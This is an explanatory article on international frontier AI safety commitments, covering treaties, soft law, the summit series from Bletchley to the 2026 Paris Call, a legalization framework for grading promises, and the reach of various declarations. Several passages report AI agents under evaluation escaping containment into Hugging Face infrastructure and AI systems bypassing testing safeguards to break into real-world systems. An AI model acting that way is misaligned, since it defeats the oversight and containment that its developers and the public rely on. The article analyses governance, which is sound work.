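# Global frontier AI safety commitments: which international agreements count, and how they compare

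## Frontier AI and the kinds of international agreement

A global frontier AI safety commitment is an international text in which governments, companies or both promise to limit severe risks from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The phrase has no official definition, and no organization keeps a list of the texts that fit it. Whether a text fits depends on who joined, whether it covers frontier AI or AI in general, what its endorsers promise to do themselves, and whether anyone checks that they do it.

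Governments have adopted international texts on AI since May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies, agreed on AI principles. The best known of the later texts, the Bletchley Declaration, was agreed at a summit in England in November 2023. The Paris Call for AI safety and security dates from 9 November 2026. Almost all of these texts are soft law, meaning they set out expectations but create no legal duty. They go by many names (recommendation, resolution, declaration, statement, call, commitments), which are a poor guide to what a government has committed to.

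### What frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the core of an AI system, the part that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or computer code. The term "general-purpose" excludes most of the AI that people have used for years. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* gives route planners and face recognition on phones as examples of AI that did not worry the governments at Bletchley.

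The same think tank defines frontier AI as the most advanced foundation models. Foundation models are deep-learning models that learn from so much varied material that they succeed at many different tasks. Deep learning is a method by which computers find patterns in large collections of text, images or sound and use them to make predictions. In 2023 the Centre's examples of frontier AI were ChatGPT, Dall-E 3, Claude and Midjourney. By 2026 the term covers newer models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and no longer covers the 2023 versions, though the definition hasn't changed. This makes agreements hard to draft. If drafters list specific models or set an amount of computing power, the text is soon out of date, but if they write only "the most capable models", companies can argue about which of them it covers. Some drafters write "advanced AI" instead, and the Bletchley Declaration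 has its own definition.

Many agreements on frontier AI include independent testing, or "evaluation", because developers learn what their models can do largely by trying them out. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read. The developers of a frontier model instead write a learning algorithm and run it on an enormous body of data. This produces a neural network, which is in effect a set of tables holding billions of numbers. Nobody can read those numbers the way they can read a program. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the makers of a neural network cannot retrace their design to find a mistake, as engineers can when a bridge collapses.

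The Centre also observed that more data and more powerful chips improve models more dependably than clever new designs do. Building frontier models is therefore expensive, and few companies can do it. Most of them are in the United States and China, according to *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* in the trade publication Biometric Update. An agreement without those two countries thus leaves out most of the companies whose conduct it is meant to change.

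By 2026 much of the concern was about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, passwords and the ability to run code. Biometric Update argues that the risk from an agent depends on its tools, credentials and network access as well as on the underlying model. The security incidents it describes all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. An agreement containing only a promise to test models before release would therefore not have prevented them. It would also have needed a promise to run the tests safely.

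### The severe risks

Agreements on frontier AI repeatedly cite the same few dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A model could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, faster or more cheaply than human attackers. It could also give a small group expertise in biological or chemical weapons that otherwise takes years of training to acquire. Both are cases of misuse, in which a person uses the model's skills to cause harm on purpose. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, can happen without an ill-intentioned user.

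This list has been fairly stable. Participants at Bletchley found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Three years later, the endorsers of the Paris Call agreed that evaluations should focus on loss of control and on malicious use in cybersecurity and in the nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical fields, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Participants at Bletchley also discussed other harms, such as bias, false information and interference in elections, and many wanted governments to tackle them alongside these risks. But AI in general can cause those harms, so a text can cover them at length without addressing frontier AI.

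In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Biometric Update reports that a United Nations (UN) scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. Two months later, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 political leaders cited AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems.

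### Treaties

Of the instruments that governments have used or proposed for AI, only treaties legally bind states. States negotiate the text, usually within an international organisation, and then sign it. Under most modern treaties, a state that has signed becomes a party only when it ratifies, which means completing its own procedure, often a vote in parliament, and formally notifying whoever keeps the treaty. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede, which has the same effect as ratifying. The parties' duties apply only once the treaty enters into force, typically after a fixed number of ratifications.

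The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. A state that has signed but not yet ratified need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. To leave, a party gives notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause and stays bound until the notice period ends.

One treaty on AI, covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is open to states from several regions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), was still negotiating it during the Bletchley summit, where the UK government recorded that several nations welcomed it as the first intergovernmental treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

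There is no treaty on frontier AI. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. On 1 December EU ministers called for work on a global agreement to begin, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico. Such proposals can take years to become binding, and a state can decline to continue at any stage.

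### Recommendations and resolutions

The OECD's founding convention distinguishes between "decisions", which bind members, and "recommendations", which do not. The 2019 AI principles are a recommendation. The OECD Council, where every member has a representative, adopts both kinds of text by mutual agreement, and a recommendation does not apply to a member that abstains. Countries outside the organisation may also adhere, and six did so in May 2019 alongside the 36 members at the time. Because adherence creates no legal duty, a government that changes its mind has no treaty to withdraw from. It can tell the organisation that it no longer adheres, or stop acting on the text without saying so.

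UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also adopts recommendations through its General Conference, which includes all its members. States do not ratify these recommendations, but members are expected to report on what they have done. The UK government noted that UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI had the broadest international applicability of any text available at the time of the Bletchley summit.

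Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote on a UN General Assembly resolution. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only recommend action to states, but it has authority over the UN's own affairs, such as budgets and new bodies. It could therefore set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it cannot oblige any country to test a model. States do not join or leave a resolution. A government that objects to one can vote against it or abstain, or explain its objections in a speech if the Assembly adopts the text without a vote. The UN Security Council can bind states, but none of the agreements in the table below comes from it.

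### Declarations, joint calls and company pledges

Officials usually negotiate a summit declaration in the weeks before the meeting, working from the host's draft. A state becomes an endorser by letting the host list its name. This involves no legal signature and needs no parliament's approval, although newspapers write that countries "signed". Attending the summit does not make a state an endorser. Participants from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit of 2025, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that only 58 countries endorsed that statement on the day, and that the United States and the United Kingdom were not among them.

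One meeting can also produce several texts with different endorsers. The countries at the Bletchley meeting agreed to a declaration on 1 November. The next day, some of them and companies that develop frontier AI agreed to state-led testing of new models before release. The UK, as chair, also wrote its own summary of the meeting, which doesn't commit any other government.

Declarations have no exit procedure. Governments rarely renounce them and more often stop mentioning them. In May 2026 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Brookings found in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 leaders' declarations that summer did not mention the process. The process did not end, but a company would notice the omission when deciding how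 much effort to put into its next report.

A leaders' joint call is looser still. It needs no conference and mainly urges others to act. The September 2026 call addresses companies, governments and UN member states. Finland's president and prime minister are both listed, while foreign ministers represent Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders of other countries can add their names, but there is no procedure for removing one. The call sets up no agency, technical thresholds or mandatory testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

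In a company pledge, firms make promises about their own conduct. A government may broker the pledge, host the ceremony and publish the text, but states do not join it. Other governments cannot enforce it under international law, and a company can leave by rewriting its own policy. The pledge becomes legally binding only if a national law or a contract incorporates it. Several participants at Bletchley already thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing.

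The Paris Call of November 2026 combines several of these forms. Six heads of state or government, executives of ten companies and four civil-society organisations endorsed it, according to *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) by the Turkish broadcaster A Haber. ABC Color reported that the leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on A Haber's list of endorsers.

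The same declaration appears under three titles. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), under the heading "diplomatic statement". The declaration is soft law, and BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it remains unclear how the commitments will be enforced.

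### The summit series

Four AI summits form a loose series with no treaty or permanent secretariat. The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. The Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, which produced government declarations and a separate company pledge. France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which ended with a declaration backed by more countries than any from the earlier three summits.

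The Paris Call of November 2026 continued contacts that political leaders and AI companies had made at the G7 summit in Évian that June. It is not part of this summit series, although the third summit was also held in Paris.

### The agreements by date

The figures below are for the day of adoption or launch, or for the first published count.

| Date | Agreement | Kind | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
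| May 2019 | OECD AI principles | OECD recommendation | 42 states |
| June 2019 | G20 AI principles | Summit declaration | 19 states and the EU |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO recommendation | 193 member states |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct | G7 leaders' text | 7 states and the EU |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | 28 states and the EU |
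| March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN General Assembly resolution | 193 members, no vote |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Summit declaration | 10 states and the EU |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company pledge | 16 companies |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Summit declaration | 27 states and the EU |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly resolution | 193 members, no vote |
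| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Treaty | 9 states and the EU signed on opening day |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Summit declaration | 58 states |
| August 2025 | Resolution on a scientific panel and a global dialogue | UN General Assembly resolution | 193 members, no vote |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Summit declaration | 86 states |
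| September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders' joint call | 20 states and the European Commission |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Joint declaration of states, companies and civil society | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil-society organisations |

These numbers measure different things. The 193 for a General Assembly resolution is the Assembly's full membership, and a government that let the text pass without a vote may have cared little about it. A treaty with ten signatures is closer to creating a legal duty than a declaration with 86 names, but it does not bind the signatories until they ratify it. The September call has 22 names but fewer than 22 countries, because Finland supplied two of the names and the European Commission is not a state.

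Signatory totals also change. The New Delhi figure of 86 comes from the headline of UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence*, and later counts may be higher. One day after the September call appeared, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, already counted 21 countries and the Commission. The Paris Call is also open to new endorsers. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not joined when BetaKit reported on it.

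## What makes an AI safety agreement global

The four tests for an agreement are reach, subject, promise and follow-up. An agreement passes on reach if its endorsers or parties cover enough of the world, or the right part of it. It passes on subject if it singles out frontier AI and its severe risks, and on promise if its endorsers state what they will do themselves. Follow-up covers any reporting, review, testing or verification that would show whether they kept the promise.

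To count, an agreement must meet the criteria for reach, subject and promise. Follow-up affects only how strong it is. A promise is still a commitment if nobody checks whether it is kept, although checks make it more reliable. Requiring outside checks would also leave very little to compare, because few international texts on AI provide for any.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) leaves compliance out of its definition of how law-like an international agreement is, because including it would have made it impossible to ask whether more law-like agreements produce more compliance. The same reasoning applies to AI, because if only kept promises counted as commitments, every commitment would have worked by definition.

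The same promise must pass all the tests. If governments promise to fund computer science courses and elsewhere note with concern that frontier models could be dangerous, they have promised nothing about frontier safety. The promise can be vague. "We will work together to understand these risks" passes, but a text containing only "developers should test their models" fails because it only says what others should do. Since the promise test is fairly easy to pass, the quality of a promise matters more than whether it passes.

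### How to grade a promise

Abbott and his co-authors, a group of political scientists and lawyers, propose grading promises on three scales. Obligation is the legal force of a rule, meaning whether a state that breaks it has to answer for the breach under international law. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the participants have given third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or write further rules. The three scales can vary independently. The table condenses the indicators they give for each.

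| Scale | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Unconditional duty, in language that shows an intent to be legally bound | Duty with reservations, conditions or an escape clause | Recommendation, or an express denial of legal effect |
| Precision | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain | Broad areas of discretion | Nobody can tell whether conduct complies |
| Delegation: disputes | Courts whose decisions bind the parties | Non-binding arbitration or mediation | Political bargaining |
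| Delegation: rules and implementation | Binding regulations with central enforcement | Coordination standards, or monitoring with publicity | Forum for negotiations |

Some treaties impose only weak obligations. Members of the International Monetary Fund are legally required only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Parties to the UN climate convention must act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements allow a party to withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. An AI treaty with clauses like these would be legally binding but would leave governments largely free to act as they chose.

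"The Concept of Legalization" illustrates precision with two traffic rules. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" sets a limit drivers know in advance. "Do not drive recklessly" has to be interpreted after the fact, which works in domestic law because a court can do it. Most areas of international relations have no such court, so the states that a vague rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. A promise of "appropriate" testing for frontier models has this weakness, since the government or company that made it also decides what is appropriate.

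A precise rule can still be lax. Drivers who normally drive at 50 mph might slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a 55 mph limit. Similarly, a rule that covers only models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power is precise, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less.

Delegation is the scale closest to follow-up, but the two differ. A government that publishes an annual report on its own conduct provides follow-up without delegating anything, while one that lets an international agency inspect its laboratories does both.

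When Abbott and his co-authors rank international arrangements by these scores, they give obligation the most weight and precision the least. US–Soviet arms control treaties rank near the top because they are binding and precise, though they involve little delegation. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a set of Cold War undertakings between East and West, scores high only on precision, because the participants made clear that it was not a treaty. The Group of 7 is in the bottom row with the balance of power, low on all three scales. Most summit declarations on AI belong between the Helsinki Final Act and the Group of 7. Abbott and his co-authors stress that the ranking is only indicative. It also doesn't measure how demanding an agreement's content is, since a non-binding declaration can contain the same words as a treaty.

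Agreements can also move up the scale. In 1985 states adopted a convention on the ozone layer that was legally binding but so general that it required little. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed rules, and over time they developed a procedure for dealing with countries that broke them. Supporters of a framework convention on AI hope for a similar path, but not all agreements follow it. The rules on whaling changed in content but stayed at about the same level of legalisation, and monetary rules became less legalised when countries moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

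### Whether soft law changes conduct

Governments have reasons to choose soft law besides wanting to avoid action. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) acknowledges that precise, binding rules have advantages, but argues that states, companies and activists often prefer softer arrangements and that the better form depends on the circumstances. States tend to use soft law where they disagree about norms and guard their autonomy closely, and both conditions hold for frontier AI.

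A non-binding text can shape what governments expect of each other, and those expectations may later become customary law or a treaty. A state that endorsed the non-binding text then finds it awkward to object to the binding version. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, but states later wrote many of its ideas into a binding covenant, and some countries put them in their constitutions.

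The sceptical view comes from a 1990s debate about treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly try to keep their agreements, and that failures usually result from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill. Their remedy was to manage compliance through clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance looks high because states mostly agree to things they would have done anyway. They argued that states will cheat on agreements that require a real sacrifice unless others can punish them.

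This objection applies more to soft law than to treaties, because governments give up almost nothing by endorsing a declaration. If 28 governments promise to "cooperate", they can comply fully by holding some meetings, which may change nothing.

The evidence doesn't settle whether binding and non-binding agreements lead to substantially different conduct, and Abbott et al. wrote that more research was needed. Governments word their agreements carefully, which suggests that they, at least, believe the form matters. States also comply for reasons unrelated to legal status, such as reputation or the hope that others will reciprocate, so the effect of any one text is hard to isolate. With AI, it is also hard to tell why companies act. A company that starts testing its models for dangerous capabilities after a summit might be responding to the summit, a new domestic law or nervous customers.

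Each side of the debate seems right about a different kind of AI promise. Reporting and technical help may be enough for promises to share test methods or set up a research network, which involve little sacrifice and mainly require skill and organisation. The sceptics have the stronger case on promises to delay releasing a powerful model while a rival goes ahead, because these demand a much greater sacrifice.

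### Two readings of "global"

On the wider reading, an agreement is global if every state may take part on equal terms, as at the UN. Supporters of this reading argue that it is fairer, because frontier models affect people in countries that had no part in building them, and those people should have a say in the rules. They also argue that narrow agreements work less well. A company could move to a country outside the agreement, and an incident could begin in one jurisdiction and do its damage in another. If governments ever ban some uses or capabilities outright, they will be able to enforce the ban only with worldwide support and monitoring.

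These arguments come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body's members served as individuals, so the report does not represent an agreed position of governments. The members added that a group of like-minded countries can miss threats that countries with other views would see.

The Advisory Body also counted who had been left out. It looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 of the 193 UN member states, or 61%, had joined none of them. The seven were:

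- the OECD AI principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial text from the Seoul summit (2024)

The 118 states that had joined none of the seven initiatives include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven.

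That last figure means less than it seems to, because one of the seven initiatives was the G7's own statement, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. The figure of 118 avoids this problem but leaves out UNESCO's recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which every UN member could take part in. The Advisory Body also used the word "parties" loosely, since none of the seven legally binds anyone and one was only a drafting group. The count also predates the later summits. Because 86 states supported the New Delhi declaration of 2026, at most about 107 could still be outside all such initiatives.

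All 193 UN member states had the right to attend the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, but accounts differ on how many did. Brookings described it as the first international AI forum with all 193 at the same table, while Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, counted delegations from 163 countries. Even the lower number far exceeds the number of countries that signed any one summit declaration.

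On the narrower reading, an agreement is global if it includes the states whose companies build frontier AI, above all the United States and China. This reading reflects the fact that decisions made in a few places create worldwide risks. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and the governments that host them. An agreement can take effect without the states that matter most. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons is in force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

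This second kind of agreement is hard to reach. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry by international agreement when it could regulate at home, and that it currently prefers not to regulate at all. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries for now. For some time, the strongest agreements that fit the narrower reading may be soft law, which requires neither enforcement nor access to weights.

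Supporters of the UN face the same obstacle. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the UN can do little beyond hosting frank discussions unless somebody persuades the US government to invest in it. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, by contrast, calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and argues that the present mix of overlapping groups better suits a fast-changing technology.

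Each reading has an awkward consequence if it is enough on its own. Under the narrower one, a private deal between the United States and China would be "global" even though the other 191 UN members had no part in it. A text that every country accepted because it required nothing of the two that matter most would be global under the wider one.

The Advisory Body noted a cost trend that gives some support to both. Any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced ones get more expensive to build. New dangerous capabilities therefore appear first in a few rich companies, and an agreement needs the states that host those companies. A few years later, the same capabilities may be cheap enough for companies or armed groups in dozens of countries, and an agreement then needs those countries too.

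An agreement can pass the reach test on either reading. Which reading it passes on affects what it can achieve, so the two results are worth recording separately.

### The reach of the Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The 28 countries make up 14.5% of the UN's 193 members, but they had about 61% of the world's population in mid-2023 (4.9 billion of 8.1 billion people), according to estimates in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024).

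India and China together account for a little over 35 percentage points of that share, and the other 26 countries for a little over 25. Population share is therefore a weak measure by itself, because India's signature adds more than those of all Western European countries combined could.

Six of the European Union's 27 members are on the list in their own right. The figures above exclude the other 21, following the Advisory Body's rule that EU membership alone does not count as taking part. If those 21 are included, Bletchley covers 49 states, a quarter of the UN's membership, but the population share rises only to 63%. New Zealand joined in October 2024, which raises the original 28 to 29.

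The regional spread, using the UN's own groups, is lopsided:

| UN regional group | Members | Countries on the Bletchley list | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | 45% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | 17% |
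| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | Brazil, Chile | 6% |
| African | 54 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 6% |
| Eastern European | 23 | Ukraine | 4% |

Every group has at least one country on the list, but representation is clearly unequal. Four of the world's ten most populous countries are missing: Pakistan, Bangladesh, Russia and Mexico. Russia is also the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not on the list. Argentina and South Africa, both G20 members, are also missing, as is every country in North Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands.

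The Bletchley Declaration does not count as global on the wider reading, because the British government decided whom to invite and about six in seven UN members did not take part. It clearly counts on the narrower reading because the United States and China both endorsed the same text, and their endorsement is the main reason to call it global.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the EU, alongside the companies, as participants in the following day's testing agreement. All ten countries were on the previous day's list, but China and India did not take part, and neither did any Chinese company. The population share fell from 61% to 11%, largely because those two countries were missing. The testing agreement came closer to a concrete promise about frontier models, but it fails the reach test on both readings.

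### Agreements that fail a test

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fails to qualify as global on reach alone. President Donald Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.

The "Super Intelligence" safety accord clearly covers frontier AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board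 receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This promise is more specific than many that governments have made at summits, but it still scores low on obligation, one of the three scales. The signatories accepted no legal duty, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

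The accord's precision is moderate and its delegation is weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer by choosing its own evaluator and a convenient test. The value of the outside audits will depend on the standards that the signatories have said they will meet to develop.

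The accord affects people all over the world, because they use these companies' models, but its membership is not international. Only one government took part, every company that signed is American, and no other state has any standing to complain if a signatory backs out. Even among American companies the coverage is incomplete, since Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Other governments, or at least Chinese developers, would have to join for the accord to count as global.

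The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 includes more states but covers a different subject. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten participate in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure technology supply chains. According to VOA (2026), a US broadcaster, the declaration is about protecting sensitive technology and the critical infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, energy and computer networks. The signatories say they will work together to stop theft and smuggling.

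That promise concerns the participants' own conduct, and it might improve safety, for instance by keeping a stolen model out of the hands of criminals. But its stated aim is economic and military security. In wording quoted by The National, an Emirati newspaper, the participants worry about losing technology that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over them. They do not promise to test models or to limit what models can do, so a company could build an uncontrollable system from secure chips without violating the declaration.

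The declaration's reach is also limited. Its ten states have about 26% of the world's population, but India alone accounts for 18 of those percentage points, and China is not among them. VOA reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, when asked about the agreement, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the sector.

Declarations on military AI can have global reach but still not count as frontier AI safety agreements, because they cover a different subject. The best known come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action from that first summit. On the narrower reading of "global", it did as well as the Bletchley Declaration did nine months later. China did not endorse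 the document from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024.

REAIM covers how armed forces use AI, including in weapons and targeting decisions, and how to keep humans responsible for the results. Much of this AI is narrow software, such as a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage, and its dangers come more from its use in battle than from a model's general abilities. The overlap with frontier AI is growing as armed forces adopt general-purpose models. But a government could follow every REAIM principle while a company on its territory released a civilian model that helped users make a biological weapon.

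## AI principles and UN discussions before November 2023

Governments had been agreeing on texts about AI for more than four years when they met at Bletchley Park. Apart from the G7's Hiroshima texts of October 2023, the main ones dealt with AI in general and covered bias, privacy, jobs, and decisions that nobody could explain to the people affected. The OECD, the G20 and UNESCO each adopted principles that mention safety. Some of that wording could apply to a frontier model, though the drafters do not seem to have had one in mind. Speakers at a UN Security Council meeting in July 2023 raised the severe risks, but the governments there adopted no text.

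### The OECD principles

The OECD started work on AI in 2016. In 2018 it convened a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. In February 2019 OpenAI also announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few plausible paragraphs at a time, which was about as far as general-purpose AI had advanced. Officials turned the experts' paper into a draft, and the OECD Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019 as OECD/LEGAL/0449.

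The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two halves. The first contains five principles, mainly for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people with an active role in building or running an AI system. The table lists the principles in their current form.

| Principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality |
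| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Respect privacy, equality and labour rights, and keep humans able to oversee AI systems |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and let those it harms challenge the result |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Make systems work properly even under misuse, and keep the means to override them |
| 1.5 Accountability | Take responsibility for systems, keep records that make them traceable, and manage risks |

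The second half contains five recommendations to governments, which are to invest in research, build up the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for labour market changes, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

Under the 2019 version of the safety principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", so that they pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. AI actors should keep track of data, processes and decisions so that someone can later work out why a system produced a given result. They should also manage risks continuously at every stage, including risks to privacy, digital security and safety, and the risk of bias.

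The reference to foreseeable misuse could cover a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. But the principle has no list of unacceptable harms and no risk threshold, and it does not require anyone to test a model before release. It also leaves open who decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and there is no court to interpret it.

Governments' own examples, collected in an OECD (2024) review of the first five years, indicate how they understood the principle. Canada requires federal institutions to publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Mexico wrote a similar guide for its federal administration, and Türkiye was compiling an inventory of national data. Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom had passed or amended laws on self-driving cars. A company could have trained and released the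 world's most capable model without being subject to any of these measures.

The OECD recommendation therefore fails the subject test, but it passes the promise test. The OECD describes a recommendation as a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to carry out. Adherents to this one undertake to "promote and implement" principles for trustworthy AI of every kind, and to follow the five recommendations in national policy. Some of these are very mild (governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research), but they concern the adherents' own conduct.

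### What the revisions added on safety

The OECD has revised the text twice, both times after the Bletchley summit. On 8 November 2023, one week after the summit began, the Council changed the definition of an AI system. The old definition covered systems with objectives defined by people, while the new one covers systems whose objectives are explicit or implicit. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that it covers generative AI. The definition includes frontier models, but also much simpler systems such as spam filters.

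The larger revision came on 3 May 2024. It made four changes that bear on safety:

- Mechanisms should exist so that people can override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or that "exhibit undesired behaviour".
- Safeguards such as human oversight should address deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and use outside a system's intended purpose.
- The phrase on unreasonable risks now covers security as well as safety.
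- AI actors should manage risks together with their suppliers and users where appropriate, under the accountability principle, which also took over the clauses on traceability.

The first of these is the closest the OECD text comes to addressing loss of control. The OECD review proposed the clause in light of discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, which it called a key topic at the UK's Bletchley summit. The summit therefore influenced the OECD principles on this point, and the clause is not evidence that the OECD addressed loss of control first.

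The principle itself does not include this explanation or refer to loss of control or the most capable models. The mechanisms need only be in place "as appropriate". They are also much easier to provide for some systems than for others. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, copies may be running on thousands of computers it cannot access.

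Some adherents doubted that the principles were enough for frontier AI. In December 2023 the OECD sent their delegates a questionnaire, and one replied that more work might be needed to assess how effective the principles were against risks from frontier systems. Others wanted the OECD to examine whether the principles applied to frontier and foundation models. The most common complaint was that governments found it hard to turn such general values into practical measures.

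The same questionnaire asked about the main risks of generative AI. Most respondents chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity, but the published ranking is based on only seven respondents, so it is weak evidence of what the adherents as a whole feared.

### Who adheres and how they report

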